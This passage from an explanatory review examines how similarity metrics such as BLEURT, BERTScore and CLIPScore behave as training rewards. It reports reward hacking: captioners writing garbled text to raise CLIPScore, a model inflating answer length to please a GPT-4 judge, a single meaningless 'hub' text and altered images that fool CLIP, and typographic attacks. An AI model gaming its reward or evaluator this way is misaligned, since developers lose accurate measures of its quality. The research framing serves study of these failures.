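Two years earlier, Shu and colleagues had reached a much more favorable conclusion about BLEURT. They trained models to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English, and BLEURT rose by between 11% and 80%. The 80% increase, for Russian, was only from 0.086 to 0.155, a difference of about a seventh of the standard deviation among individual translations. BLEU fell for three of the four languages, including a drop from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese.

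Shu and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese. Adequacy meant that a translation had the right meaning, and coverage meant that it left nothing out. The table combines the three languages and gives the share of comparisons that each model won; the rest were ties. "Smoothed BLEU" is a version of BLEU suited to single sentences.

| Comparison | Adequacy | Coverage |
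|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against ordinary model | 24% to 22% | 23% to 17% |
| BLEU-trained against ordinary model | 26% to 16% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

The paper concludes that training on BLEURT tends to improve both adequacy and coverage. But each row is based on at most 150 comparisons, so the adequacy lead in the first row is about three sentences. For Japanese, the BLEURT-trained model lost more often than it won. Coverage looks better, but a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the raters had no preference. The model trained on smoothed BLEU had a larger adequacy lead over the ordinary model than the BLEURT-trained model did.

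Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which training had sharply raised the BLEURT score but lowered smoothed BLEU. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. This shows that the models were still translating, but not how often training helped overall, because they chose translations with large BLEURT gains.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and in that direction Yan and colleagues found no collapse either. The studies also used different versions of BLEURT and different training methods. Instead of weighing all the candidates, Shu and colleagues compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten:

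Loss = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

Here s is the model's own score for a candidate, and the margin m grows with the gap between the two candidates' BLEURT scores. Once the model scores the best candidate at least m higher than the other, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. This cutoff may make collapse less likely, but neither study tested the same method in both directions.

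### Similarity rewards for explanations and long answers

Since 2025, researchers have used similarity as a reward for answers that have no single correct wording. Most use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how they compare. If an answer gets a reward r, and the group has average reward r̄ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

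A = (r − r̄)/σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation σ removes the scale of the scores, so small differences that are mostly noise can affect training as much as large, meaningful ones. For example, four answers with BERTScores of 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83 get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so do four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

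Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared BERTScore and ROUGE-L with a reward model of their own, PrefBERT. Like BLEURT, PrefBERT reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a human rating. Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on questions from Reddit and general instructions. GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5:

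| Reward | 1.5-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |

Training on BERTScore made the smaller model's answers much worse, although it still wrote answers rather than one universal text. Low-quality references may explain much of this, because a model trained to imitate poor answers gets worse even if the similarity score works as intended. The largest drop, from 3.61 to 2.34, was on the Reddit questions, where the references are casual posts that Li and colleagues say may be low-quality or factually wrong. Ordinary training on the same references gave a similar result, 2.18.

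Human ratings of the larger model's answers barely changed after training on BERTScore. Four of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, and the average was 3.21 before training and 3.23 after. The published average for PrefBERT is 3.36, but that can't be right, because its ratings on the three question sets were 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6. The model trained on BERTScore didn't show the repetition that F1 allows, and its rate of repeated word pairs stayed between 4% and 5%.

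The clearest reward hacking occurred with a larger reward model trained on human preferences. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with it wrote 710 words per answer, up from 194 before training. GPT-4 scored these answers 3.99, while the human raters scored them 2.55.

Li and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy separately. GPT-4 and the human raters gave a single grade after considering factuality, relevance, clarity, conciseness and completeness. Li and colleagues found that people preferred PrefBERT's answers to the original model's because those answers followed instructions better and were more fluent.

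Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used cosine similarity to train a model that answers and explains questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. They compared the embedding of each explanation, g, with that of a tutor's explanation, t. Most explanations have high cosines with one another, so they subtracted the similarity to an average explanation, a:

reward = 4 × (cos(g, t) − cos(g, a))

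The subtraction removes what all explanations have in common, but it leaves what a correct explanation shares with a wrong one about the same question.

Three language models then compared explanations from different versions to produce Elo ratings, as in chess. The version trained on cosine similarity scored 1,554, and one trained on ROUGE-L scored 1,507. By the usual Elo formula, the judges would prefer the cosine version about 57% of the time. The two versions' final answers were about equally accurate, with 58.1% correct for cosine and 58.0% for ROUGE-L. Training also separately rewarded both versions for choosing the correct answer, which is probably the main reason they were much more accurate than the original model, which got 46.5% correct.

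Factual accuracy was measured only for the final answers. The judges considered the explanations' logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, but nobody checked whether the individual statements were true. An explanation can reach the right option through a false claim about biology and still resemble the tutor's explanation.

A third study, *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), used BERTScore as one of four rewards for a model that plays film characters. The model watched a clip, described it, reasoned about it and then produced a line of dialogue, which BERTScore compared with a reference line. The other rewards assessed the output's format, the similarity between the description and the video, and whether the description and reasoning made the reference line easier to predict.

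GPT-5-mini gave the model an average score of 73.1 out of 100 when the format and BERTScore rewards had weights of 1.0 and the other two rewards had weights of 0.8. The average was 70.3 when BERTScore had a weight of 1.2 and the other rewards 1.0, barely above the 69.8 the model scored before reinforcement learning. BERTScore's share of the total weight was nearly the same in both versions (27.8% in the better one and 28.6% in the worse one), so the comparison gives little support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that too much emphasis on similarity leads to superficial matching. The main results come from single training runs, so chance may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues report no version without BERTScore, so its contribution is unknown.

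One of this study's three grades covered whether the model perceived the clip correctly or hallucinated, which was the closest the study came to checking facts. After training, the model also answered questions about other videos more accurately, by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Neither result isolates the effect of BERTScore.

### Does similarity training make outputs more or less true?

In theory, similarity training could encourage guessing. Suppose the reference is again "The drug reduced deaths by 12 percent in adults", and the model hasn't learned the figure. It can omit the figure and write "The drug reduced deaths in adults", which is true, or guess and write "The drug reduced deaths by 21 percent in adults", which is false.

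With the similarities invented earlier, the false sentence has a BERTScore of 0.966. In the shorter sentence, all six words match at 0.98, so precision is 0.98. But "by", "12" and "percent" in the reference have no close match. If their best matches average 0.60, recall is 0.85 and F1 is 0.91. The false sentence scores higher than the true one that omits the figure, so training would push the model to state a figure whether or not it had a basis for one. None of the studies in this section tested for this effect.

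The available evidence on facts is more positive, though part of it concerns BLEU, which doesn't use embeddings. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU as the reward for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. It then measured factual precision with VeriScore, which splits answers into claims and checks each one:

| Question set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learned reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
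| FreshQA | 57.2% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| LongFact | 82.6% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
| AskHistorians | 48.4% | 45.0% | 49.4% |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest precision on all three sets, so any incentive to guess was small or outweighed by the benefit of moving closer to good references. BLEU may also create a weaker incentive to guess than BERTScore does, because BLEU gives no credit for a wrong number that resembles the right one.

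The most direct evidence about BERTScore comes from work on generating chest X-ray reports. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined BERTScore with rewards designed to check facts. One of these rewards gave credit for naming the same diseases and body parts as the reference report. It would treat "The left-sided pleural effusion has increased" as a match for "There is no left pleural effusion", so it could lead a system to report too much disease. They therefore added an entailment model to reject contradictions. Their system improved a measure of clinical accuracy by 22.1 points, but the design doesn't show how much of that came from BERTScore.

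Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, tested BERTScore as the only reward. Training on it improved all seven of their measures, including those meant to capture clinical correctness. Some of the gain on one measure, GREEN, may come from longer reports, which GREEN tends to favor. RadGraph-F1, which counts the medical findings and relations that two reports share, measures factual agreement more directly but did much worse as a reward. Training on it improved only the RadGraph-F1 score and produced very short reports.

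X-ray reports are an easy case for BERTScore because they use a limited vocabulary and two correct reports on the same image have to mention much the same findings. Making a report more similar to the reference is therefore likely to make it more accurate. Scialom and Hill likewise found high correlations for tasks with few correct outputs and low correlations for open questions. The clinical measures also compare each report with the reference, not the X-ray, so they can't detect an error that appears in both texts.

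## What happens when captions or images are optimized for CLIP similarity?

A captioning model trained only to raise CLIPScore writes repetitive, garbled captions that name much of what a picture shows. Adding a second reward, for grammar or for overlap with human captions, makes the captions readable, but the main studies of this method didn't count false statements. Steering image generators by CLIP similarity raised the score more than it improved how well people thought the images matched the text.

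### A captioner trained on CLIPScore

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wanted to generate more detailed captions. Human captions in the standard datasets often mention only the most obvious objects, and a model that imitates them leaves out other details too. CLIP compares a caption with the image itself, so it might reward a correct detail that no human caption mentions.

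They first trained a captioning model to reproduce human captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. After 15 passes through the data, they trained it for 25 more with CLIPScore as the reward. At each step the model writes two captions for an image. It builds the "greedy" caption by always taking the most probable next word. For the "beam" caption, it keeps several unfinished captions in play and chooses among them at the end. Training then changes the model's parameters in the direction

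(CLIPScore of beam caption − CLIPScore of greedy caption) × ∇ log P(beam caption)

If the beam caption scores 0.80 and the greedy one 0.75, the difference is 0.05 and training makes the beam caption more probable. If the beam caption scores lower, training makes it less probable. Grammar and truth affect the result only through their effect on CLIPScore.

The table compares this training with several alternatives. CIDEr is an older metric that counts the words and short phrases a caption shares with human captions, giving more weight to rare ones. The last column shows how often CLIP, given only the caption, ranked the right image first.

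| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | BERTScore | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 0.937 | 21.8% |
| Then CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 0.942 | 20.9% |
| Then CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 0.882 | 42.5% |
| Then CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 0.941 | 24.4% |
| Then CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 0.924 | 35.8% |

Training on CLIPScore alone raised the score from 0.758 to 0.860, a rise of only 0.04 in the underlying cosine, while CIDEr fell by 90%. One caption for an airport photo starts sensibly by describing rows of parked planes, but ends "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

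Some of the fall in CIDEr comes from added detail, because CIDEr gives no credit for correct observations that the human captions lack. But added detail can't explain a score as low as 11.2, because the captions from the version with a grammar reward are also more detailed than ordinary ones, and they scored 71.0.

The garbled captions do contain information about their images. In a search for the image matching each caption, CLIP ranked the right one first for 42.5% of the garbled captions, compared with 29.5% of the human captions. This doesn't mean the garbled captions are better descriptions, because the search used ViT-B/32, the same version of CLIP that calculates CLIPScore, and training had optimized only the garbled captions for that model.

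BERTScore, which compares the captions with human ones, fell by only 6%, from 0.937 to 0.882. Both scores look high, so the collapse is visible only to a reader who knows that raw BERTScores usually vary little. If unrelated sentences average 0.83, a realistic baseline for English, the rescaled score falls by about half, from 0.63 to 0.31. The drop of 0.055 in the raw score is also 11 times the difference between the model trained by imitation and the one trained on CIDEr, both of which wrote normal sentences.

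Even after rescaling, BERTScore fell less than CIDEr did. That is partly reasonable, since the garbled captions still name planes and a terminal.

### A reward for grammar

To make the captions readable, Cho and colleagues gave CLIP's text encoder some training in grammar. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. A small added network, the grammar head, learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies. Its output g is the estimated probability that a caption is grammatical, and the new reward is

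R = 2 × CLIPScore + g

Suppose a garbled caption has a CLIPScore of 0.86 and a g of 0.05, while a readable one has a CLIPScore of 0.79 and a g of 0.95. The readable caption's reward is 2.53, much higher than the garbled caption's 1.77, despite its lower CLIPScore.

The grammar head never receives the image, so it gives about the same score g to a true caption and a false one that is equally well formed. Some of the damaged captions it trains on are false, since swapping two nouns can turn "a dog chasing a cat" into "a cat chasing a dog". But without the image, the grammar head can learn at most which of the two is more common.

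In one of the paper's examples, a photo of an airport, the model trained with the grammar reward wrote that the planes were "parked on a wet airport terminal". Cho and colleagues point to "wet" as a detail that the CIDEr-trained model missed, and a human caption confirms that the tarmac was wet. But "on a terminal" literally means on top of the building. CLIP is only weakly sensitive to word order, so the CLIP reward does little to correct this error.

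People preferred captions from the model trained on CLIPScore and grammar to those from the CIDEr-trained model. Ten raters compared captions for 50 images on each of five questions, giving 500 votes per question. On overall quality, the model trained on CLIPScore and grammar got 51.0% of the votes and the CIDEr-trained model got 30.8%; the rest were ties. Its lead over the model trained only by imitation was much smaller, at 49.0% to 41.8%. On how well the captions described relations between objects, those two models were almost even (44.6% to 44.2%). The raters didn't judge captions from the model trained on CLIPScore alone.

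Votes for the better caption don't measure how many errors each caption contains, so a caption with three correct details and one invented detail could beat a caption with only one correct detail.

Cho and colleagues also measured detail by word recall. Five people per image wrote phrases about its background, its objects and the relations between them, and a caption's score is the share of their words that it contains. On background words, the model trained on CLIPScore alone scored 20.8 and the CIDEr-trained model scored 13.1. The CLIPScore model's garbled captions also scored higher on objects and relations, although people would hardly call them better descriptions.

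Word recall does not penalize extra words, whether they are true or false. It can even give credit for contradictory answers. In one example, some annotators describe a parked car as blue and another describes it as black, so a caption could earn credit with either color.

### Replications with other encoders

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, repeated the experiment with three image encoders and found the same failure with each. They also counted how many words each caption repeats. Even a normal caption repeats some, usually "a" or "of". These are the results for captioners that used ViT-B/32 to process the images:

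| Reward | Repeated words per caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 1.5 | 112.4 |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| PAC-S | 5.1 | 40.7 |
| Self-Cap | 2.6 | 81.4 |

PAC-S uses a version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions. The extra training helped, but captions optimized for PAC-S still contain phrases such as "in the living room area area".

In their own method, Self-Cap, Moratelli and colleagues use the failures as training data. They first trained one captioner on CLIPScore and another on PAC-S, and collected the flawed captions from both. They then trained CLIP to give those captions a low similarity to the images and human captions a high one, and used the corrected CLIP as the reward for a new captioner.

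They also damaged captions by hand, much as Cho and colleagues had done, by repeating, removing, swapping and replacing words. Correcting the reward with only these captions gave a CIDEr score of 41.2, about half of Self-Cap's 81.4. Errors that a model produces when trained to raise a score apparently help correct that score more than errors that researchers think of in advance. But the correction covers only the faults in the collected captions, and Self-Cap's captions still repeat more words than ordinary ones.

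The method could also teach CLIP to reject false statements, if the flawed captions contained many of them and the human captions didn't. Moratelli and colleagues didn't test this. They measured repetition, overlap with human captions, CLIP-based similarity and how well CLIP could find the image from the caption. One of their test sets, VizWiz, consists of photographs taken by blind people, who couldn't easily notice an invented object in a fluent caption.

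Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *L-CLIPScore*, got a milder version of the collapse with a compressed copy of CLIP. Their model takes up 99 megabytes instead of 338, and as a judge of existing captions it is about as good as the original. On FOIL, where one caption of each pair names a wrong object, it preferred the true caption 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.7% for full-size CLIP. As a reward, it did badly on its own:

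| Reward | CIDEr | L-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 114.5 | 76.3 |
| L-CLIPScore | 47.2 | 82.3 |
| L-CLIPScore with reference captions | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| CIDEr and L-CLIPScore with references, half each | 118.7 | 77.7 |

The second row shows a limit of tests like FOIL. A metric can pick the true caption from existing captions nine times out of ten and still push a captioner optimized for it toward broken sentences. FOIL contains only well-formed captions, so it doesn't test how the metric scores a caption like the airport one.

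### What mixed rewards leave open

Adding CIDEr to the reward prevents the collapse because repeated words and broken phrases seldom match a human caption. The exact proportions hardly matter, since the CIDEr score stayed between 115 and 117 when Li and colleagues varied L-CLIPScore's share of the reward from 30% to 70%.

One reason may be that CIDEr scores vary much more from caption to caption than CLIP similarities do. Training responds to differences between captions, so even a modest share of CIDEr could dominate. That would also explain why adding CLIPScore to CIDEr in the 2022 experiment raised CLIPScore only from 0.759 to 0.772. If so, the mixture is safe largely because it optimizes CLIP similarity only weakly.

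Human captions can constrain a new caption's grammar much better than its facts. In one example from Li and colleagues, a photo shows someone holding a decorated doughnut. The model trained on the mixed reward added "a glass of wine", which none of the human captions mentions, and Li and colleagues count this as an improvement. The addition may be correct, but an invented glass of wine would also be missing from the human captions, and they don't report checking the picture. CLIP similarity can't show whether the wine is there either, because CLIP often scores a caption with a plausible extra object higher than the accurate one.

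An earlier system used no human captions in its reward. In *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) connected the language model GPT-2 to CLIP's image encoder. They left GPT-2 unchanged and trained only the connection, rewarding similarity between the image and GPT-2's text. To keep the text fluent, they added a penalty for departing from GPT-2's usual output, a reward for text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability, and a penalty for repetition.

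The system wrote readable text in several styles, but some of it contained clear factual errors. For a photo of a monk with an umbrella under a clear sky, its caption correctly said the weather was clear, but its blog post described a walk in the rain. Umbrellas and rain often appear together in captions, so mentioning rain may well have raised the similarity. The system also miscounted the people at a table. Yu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the system's mistakes, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

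The experiments show that a second reward can restore grammar and stop repetition while keeping some of the extra detail that CLIP encourages. It is still unclear whether that detail is more or less accurate than ordinary captions. To find out, people would have to check each object, color, number and relation in the captions against the photographs, and none of these four studies reports doing that.

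### Texts and images that match almost everything

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for a single text that would score well with any image, rather than a different garbled caption for each one. With ViT-B/32, they found a meaningless string of 23 tokens that averages a CLIPScore of 0.842 on COCO photographs, where human captions average 0.759. The string scores higher than the human caption on 78.6% of the images. It exploits CLIPScore much as the universal translations exploit BLEURT.

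A hub is a point that lies unusually close to many unrelated points. Hubs are common in spaces with many dimensions, and they are easier to exploit in CLIP's shared space because images and texts occupy separate regions. A human caption's cosine similarity with its own image averages only about 0.30. A text whose vector lies outside the normal text region and closer to the middle of the images can reach 0.34 with most of them, which is higher than the average for human captions.

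The captioner trained on CLIPScore averaged 0.860 on the same collection with the same version of CLIP. A high average can therefore come from captions that identify their images fairly well or from one meaningless text repeated for every image. The readable captions from the grammar reward averaged only 0.793, so CLIPScore alone would rank the repeated text above captions that people liked. Checking whether each caption retrieves the right image would expose the repeated text, because a fixed text always retrieves the same image, but it would not expose a caption with one false detail.

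Deguchi and colleagues tested ten versions of CLIP and similar models. In the most extreme case, the meaningless text won on 90.0% of COCO images, although that model agrees well with human ratings of ordinary captions. The advantage was smaller on nocaps, a collection with many objects that COCO lacks. The same text won on 41.1% of images there, while the text for ViT-B/32 won on 71.1%.

These texts are gibberish, so a fluency check would catch them. Images are harder to screen. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* that small changes can turn an ordinary image into a hub while it still looks much the same to a person. In a search of 5,000 images using 25,000 captions as queries, one altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 captions.

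Each image in that collection has five captions, so perfect retrieval would rank it first five times. The most common natural hub, an unaltered image, ranked first 102 times. Hubs therefore cause some errors without an attacker, but an attacker can make the problem about 200 times worse. In both cases, a high similarity is weak evidence that the image shows what the query describes.

Training CLIP to score captions better can also create hubs, which are caption embeddings that are overly similar to many images. *SPECS* (2025) describes a version of CLIP trained to give captions higher scores as they gain correct detail. It became better at scoring long captions, but it also produced some hubs and became worse at finding matching images.

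### Words written in a picture

CLIP can also respond to writing in an image. Web images often contain words, on signs, packaging and posters, and the accompanying text may repeat them. Recognizing the repeated words makes it easier to match an image with its text, so CLIP's training rewards some ability to read.

CLIP may match a picture with a word written in it instead of the object it shows. This can happen when someone puts a label with the name of a different object on a piece of fruit, or adds the word to the photo afterwards. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

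This means a false caption can get a high CLIPScore because the image contains the same words. A photo of an empty table with a sign reading "fresh bread" could raise the score of the caption "There is fresh bread on the table". Similarly, an image generator may be able to raise the similarity by drawing the words of a prompt without showing what the prompt describes.

### Steering and tuning image generators

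OpenAI researchers compared CLIP's verdicts on generated images with people's in 2021. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, built a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps. They tried two ways of making the image fit a text prompt:

- With CLIP guidance, each step also moves the image in the direction that raises its similarity to the prompt in CLIP's embedding space.
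- With classifier-free guidance, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference. CLIP isn't involved.

CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than the other method. People nevertheless preferred the images made without CLIP. The table gives Elo ratings from pairwise comparisons:

| Method | Fit to the caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
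| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 62% of the time for fit to the caption and 71% for realism. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding images that CLIP scores too highly. They guided the images with a CLIP model they had trained themselves and scored them with a separate, public one. If they were right, images that get inflated scores from one CLIP model can also get them from another.

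CLIP guidance still matched the caption much better than no guidance did. The same formula gives it a 69% chance of winning on fit to the caption, but only 52% on realism. CLIP similarity therefore contained useful information about the prompt, but it overstated the improvement. The comparison probably also makes CLIP guidance look better than it should, because Nichol and colleagues first used human ratings to choose the best strength for each method. Someone relying only on the CLIP score would have chosen stronger guidance.

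Using CLIP to choose among finished images seems safer than using it to guide their generation. Selection can only pick from what the generator already produces, whereas guidance can alter an image in ways that no ordinary image would show. In the same paper, people compared GLIDE's images with those of DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI generator. GLIDE won 83% of the comparisons on fit to the caption when DALL-E's images came straight from the model, and 71% when CLIP picked the best of many DALL-E images. Those figures imply that people would prefer DALL-E's CLIP-selected images to its unselected ones about two thirds of the time. Selection hardly changed how the images compared on realism.

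More recent work uses reinforcement learning to change the generator itself. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a small generator, on several rewards. One was HPS, a version of CLIP trained further to predict which images people prefer. The experiments didn't include plain CLIP similarity as a reward, but it should be easier to exploit than HPS.

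Training on HPS alone produced vivid, oversaturated images, and quality measures began to fall sharply after about 1,200 steps. All the rewards led to images with structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, with one image showing such faults and the other free of them. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 108 pairs (53%), about what guessing would achieve. A reward they designed to detect these faults did so in 161.

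Despite the damage, some scores improved before the collapse. On a separate benchmark called WISE, training on HPS raised the generator's scores for realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and for consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296. Adding the fault detector raised realism further, to 0.576, but hardly changed consistency (0.300). Other measures of fit to the prompt fell during training on HPS, so it isn't clear whether the images became more accurate.

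*AR-GRPO* (2025) included CLIP similarity among its rewards but reduced the score to three values, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, to limit reward hacking. A tiny rise in similarity therefore usually leaves the reward unchanged, which weakens the incentive for meaningless gains. But an image that CLIP wrongly scores high enough to reach the next value still receives the full reward for it. The CLIP reward stayed fairly level during training while several others rose, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a generator is strongly optimized for CLIP similarity.

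### Filtering training data

Developers also use CLIP similarity to choose the images and captions that other models train on. The nonprofit LAION used it to build LAION-5B, a 2022 collection of nearly six billion image-text pairs from the web. LAION calculated similarities with CLIP's ViT-B/32 model and discarded English pairs whose cosine similarity was below 0.28. This cutoff and similar ones for other languages removed about 90% of the candidate pairs.

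The filter's cutoff, a cosine of 0.28, is a CLIPScore of 0.70. Human captions in the COCO results average 0.759, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve, the filter would discard roughly 23% of these captions, even though people wrote them for those images, but only 4% of the pairs in which the meaningless text of Deguchi and colleagues replaced the caption.

Hardly any web data contains text designed to fool CLIP. Much of it pairs an image with unrelated text, which CLIP is very good at detecting, so filtering by CLIP similarity probably removes a lot of useless material. The filter is much less suited to removing captions that name the right objects but get a color, number or position wrong. It probably also favors images that contain the words of their captions, because matching text raises the similarity whatever else the image shows. A model trained on the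 filtered pairs would then get extra practice at reading text in images instead of recognizing what is in them.

Models trained on filtered data still have hubs. Of the ten models that Deguchi and colleagues tested, three were trained on filtered collections from LAION and three on collections that Apple filtered with its own CLIP-style network. On COCO, the meaningless texts scored higher than human captions on 58% to 66% of images for the LAION models, 77% to 90% for the Apple models, and 55% to 79% for three of OpenAI's original models. These figures don't show which filter is worse, because each model had its own text and the search for that text may have worked better for some models than for others.

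## Can similarity scores be repaired so that they catch factual errors?

Researchers have only partly repaired similarity scores. Newer versions are better at detecting invented objects, negated sentences and translations unrelated to their source, but each repair mostly helps with the errors its designers targeted. The scores still often miss wrong numbers, sizes and roles. Methods that process both texts together, or the image together with the caption, tend to be more accurate, but they need much more computation and also make mistakes.

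### Comparing with the source instead of a reference

The simplest repair keeps the formula and changes the text on the other side of the comparison. Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, blame much of BERTScore's poor record on reference summaries, which leave out most of the article and often add outside knowledge. They propose SBERTScore, which gives each sentence of the summary and of the article its own embedding. Each summary sentence s keeps its highest cosine with any article sentence d, and the score is the average:

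SBERTScore = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(sᵢ, dⱼ)

SBERTScore was tested on summaries from nine labelled datasets. The results are given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries a method accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. SBERTScore got 49.9% when it compared summaries with reference summaries and 77.9% when it compared them with the source articles. BERTScore precision rose almost as much, from 50.0% to 75.9%, so most of the gain comes from using the article. FRANK and *TRUE* had already used BERTScore to compare text with its source, so their modest results include this repair.

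The table shows each method's balanced accuracy and the time it took to score 1,000 summaries. SummaC is the entailment method that compares sentences in pairs. QuestEval and QAFactEval generate and answer questions.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Both together | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 69.2% | 69.5% | 75.9% | 36 |
| SBERTScore | 72.0% | 60.5% | 77.9% | 67 |
| SummaC, basic version | 68.6% | 57.7% | 78.2% | 207 |
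| SummaC, with extra training | 73.7% | 60.4% | 78.9% | 233 |
| QuestEval | 67.0% | 66.5% | 75.8% | 1,914 |
| QAFactEval | 75.7% | 70.5% | 81.7% | not timed |

Every method looks better on the combined data than on either CNN/Daily Mail or XSum alone. As in FRANK, the two collections have different error rates, so a method can gain accuracy by distinguishing one collection from the other. SBERTScore scores about three points higher than BERTScore on CNN/Daily Mail but nine points lower on XSum. Ye and colleagues suspect that SBERTScore does badly on XSum because most of those summaries are a single sentence, which leaves nothing to average.

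SBERTScore performs about as well as the basic entailment model and runs in a third of the time, but it is better at accepting correct summaries than at catching errors. Among the CNN/Daily Mail summaries labeled by error type, it caught 45% of the wrong noun phrases built from the article's material and wrongly flagged 48% of the correct summaries, so it was no better than chance at this kind of error. Basic SummaC did no better, catching 63% of these errors and wrongly flagging 69% of the correct summaries.

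Combining methods helped only a little. Ye and colleagues accepted a summary only if both SBERTScore and QuestEval accepted it. Compared with using SBERTScore alone, this lowered the share of all summaries wrongly accepted from 8.4% to 6.1% but raised the share wrongly rejected from 14.1% to 16.6%.

### Translations that have nothing to do with their source

Similarity scores are well suited to catching off-topic translations, because embeddings are good at representing topic. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) imagine a system that receives a sentence about a marvelous view from a window and writes "The staff were very friendly and helpful". The source and translation are also in different languages, so a false translation can't score well just by reusing the source's words.

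Dale and colleagues measured the cosine between German sentences and their English translations with LaBSE, an embedding model trained to match translations across languages. Their data consists of 3,415 translations that other methods had marked as suspicious. People judged 323 of them to be hallucinations, some fully detached from the source and others only partly, and found lesser errors in another 1,044. These are the ROC AUCs:

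| Method | Fully detached | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 98.5% | 91.7% |
| Entailment in both directions | 98.7% | 90.9% |
| Translation model's own confidence | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| COMET-QE (predicts quality ratings) | 66.1% | 70.2% |

LaBSE's cosine similarity detects fully detached translations nearly perfectly, as well as entailment does. It is less useful for detecting hallucinations in general. To catch 90% of them, it has to flag about 1,120 translations, only 26% of which are hallucinations. It also misses most of the lesser errors, including the kind that ordinary readers are least likely to notice.

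Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, tested LaBSE on smaller errors. They damaged correct English translations of Sinhala sentences by changing names or numbers, swapping subject and object, replacing words with their opposites, or having a model rewrite the sentence with a lot of randomness. LaBSE had a ROC AUC of 88.2%. A detector that processes the source and the translation together reached 97.2%, and adding LaBSE to it raised this only to 97.9%.

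The detector had an advantage because it trained on the same kinds of damage. A version that never received the Sinhala text still reached 85.0%, so some of the damage is visible in the English alone. Some labels are also wrong, because any random rewrite whose BERTScore with the original was below 0.92 counted as an error, including some harmless paraphrases. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, warn that embedding-based detection can also perform worse in languages with little training data, such as Sinhala.

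### Scoring nouns, phrases and parts of the image

CLIPScore represents a whole caption by one vector, so an invented object may barely affect it. Oh and Hwang add a separate score for each of the caption's N nouns:

F-CLIPScore = (CLIPScore of the caption + sum of the nouns' CLIPScores) / (N + 1)

Suppose a photo shows a woman with a racquet, and an accurate caption gets a CLIPScore of 0.75. F-CLIPScore averages that score with the score of each noun alone. If "woman" gets 0.55 and "racquet" 0.60, the average is 0.63. A false caption that adds a car might get a slightly higher CLIPScore, 0.77, but if "car" alone gets only 0.35, the caption's F-CLIPScore is 0.57, lower than the accurate caption's.

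On OHD-Caps, CLIPScore is usually higher for a caption with an invented object than for the correct caption. Without any training, this method raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 22.6% to 62.2% on two of the three sets of images and from 12.4% to 46.6% on the third. CLIP models trained on this kind of false caption reached 84% to 89%.

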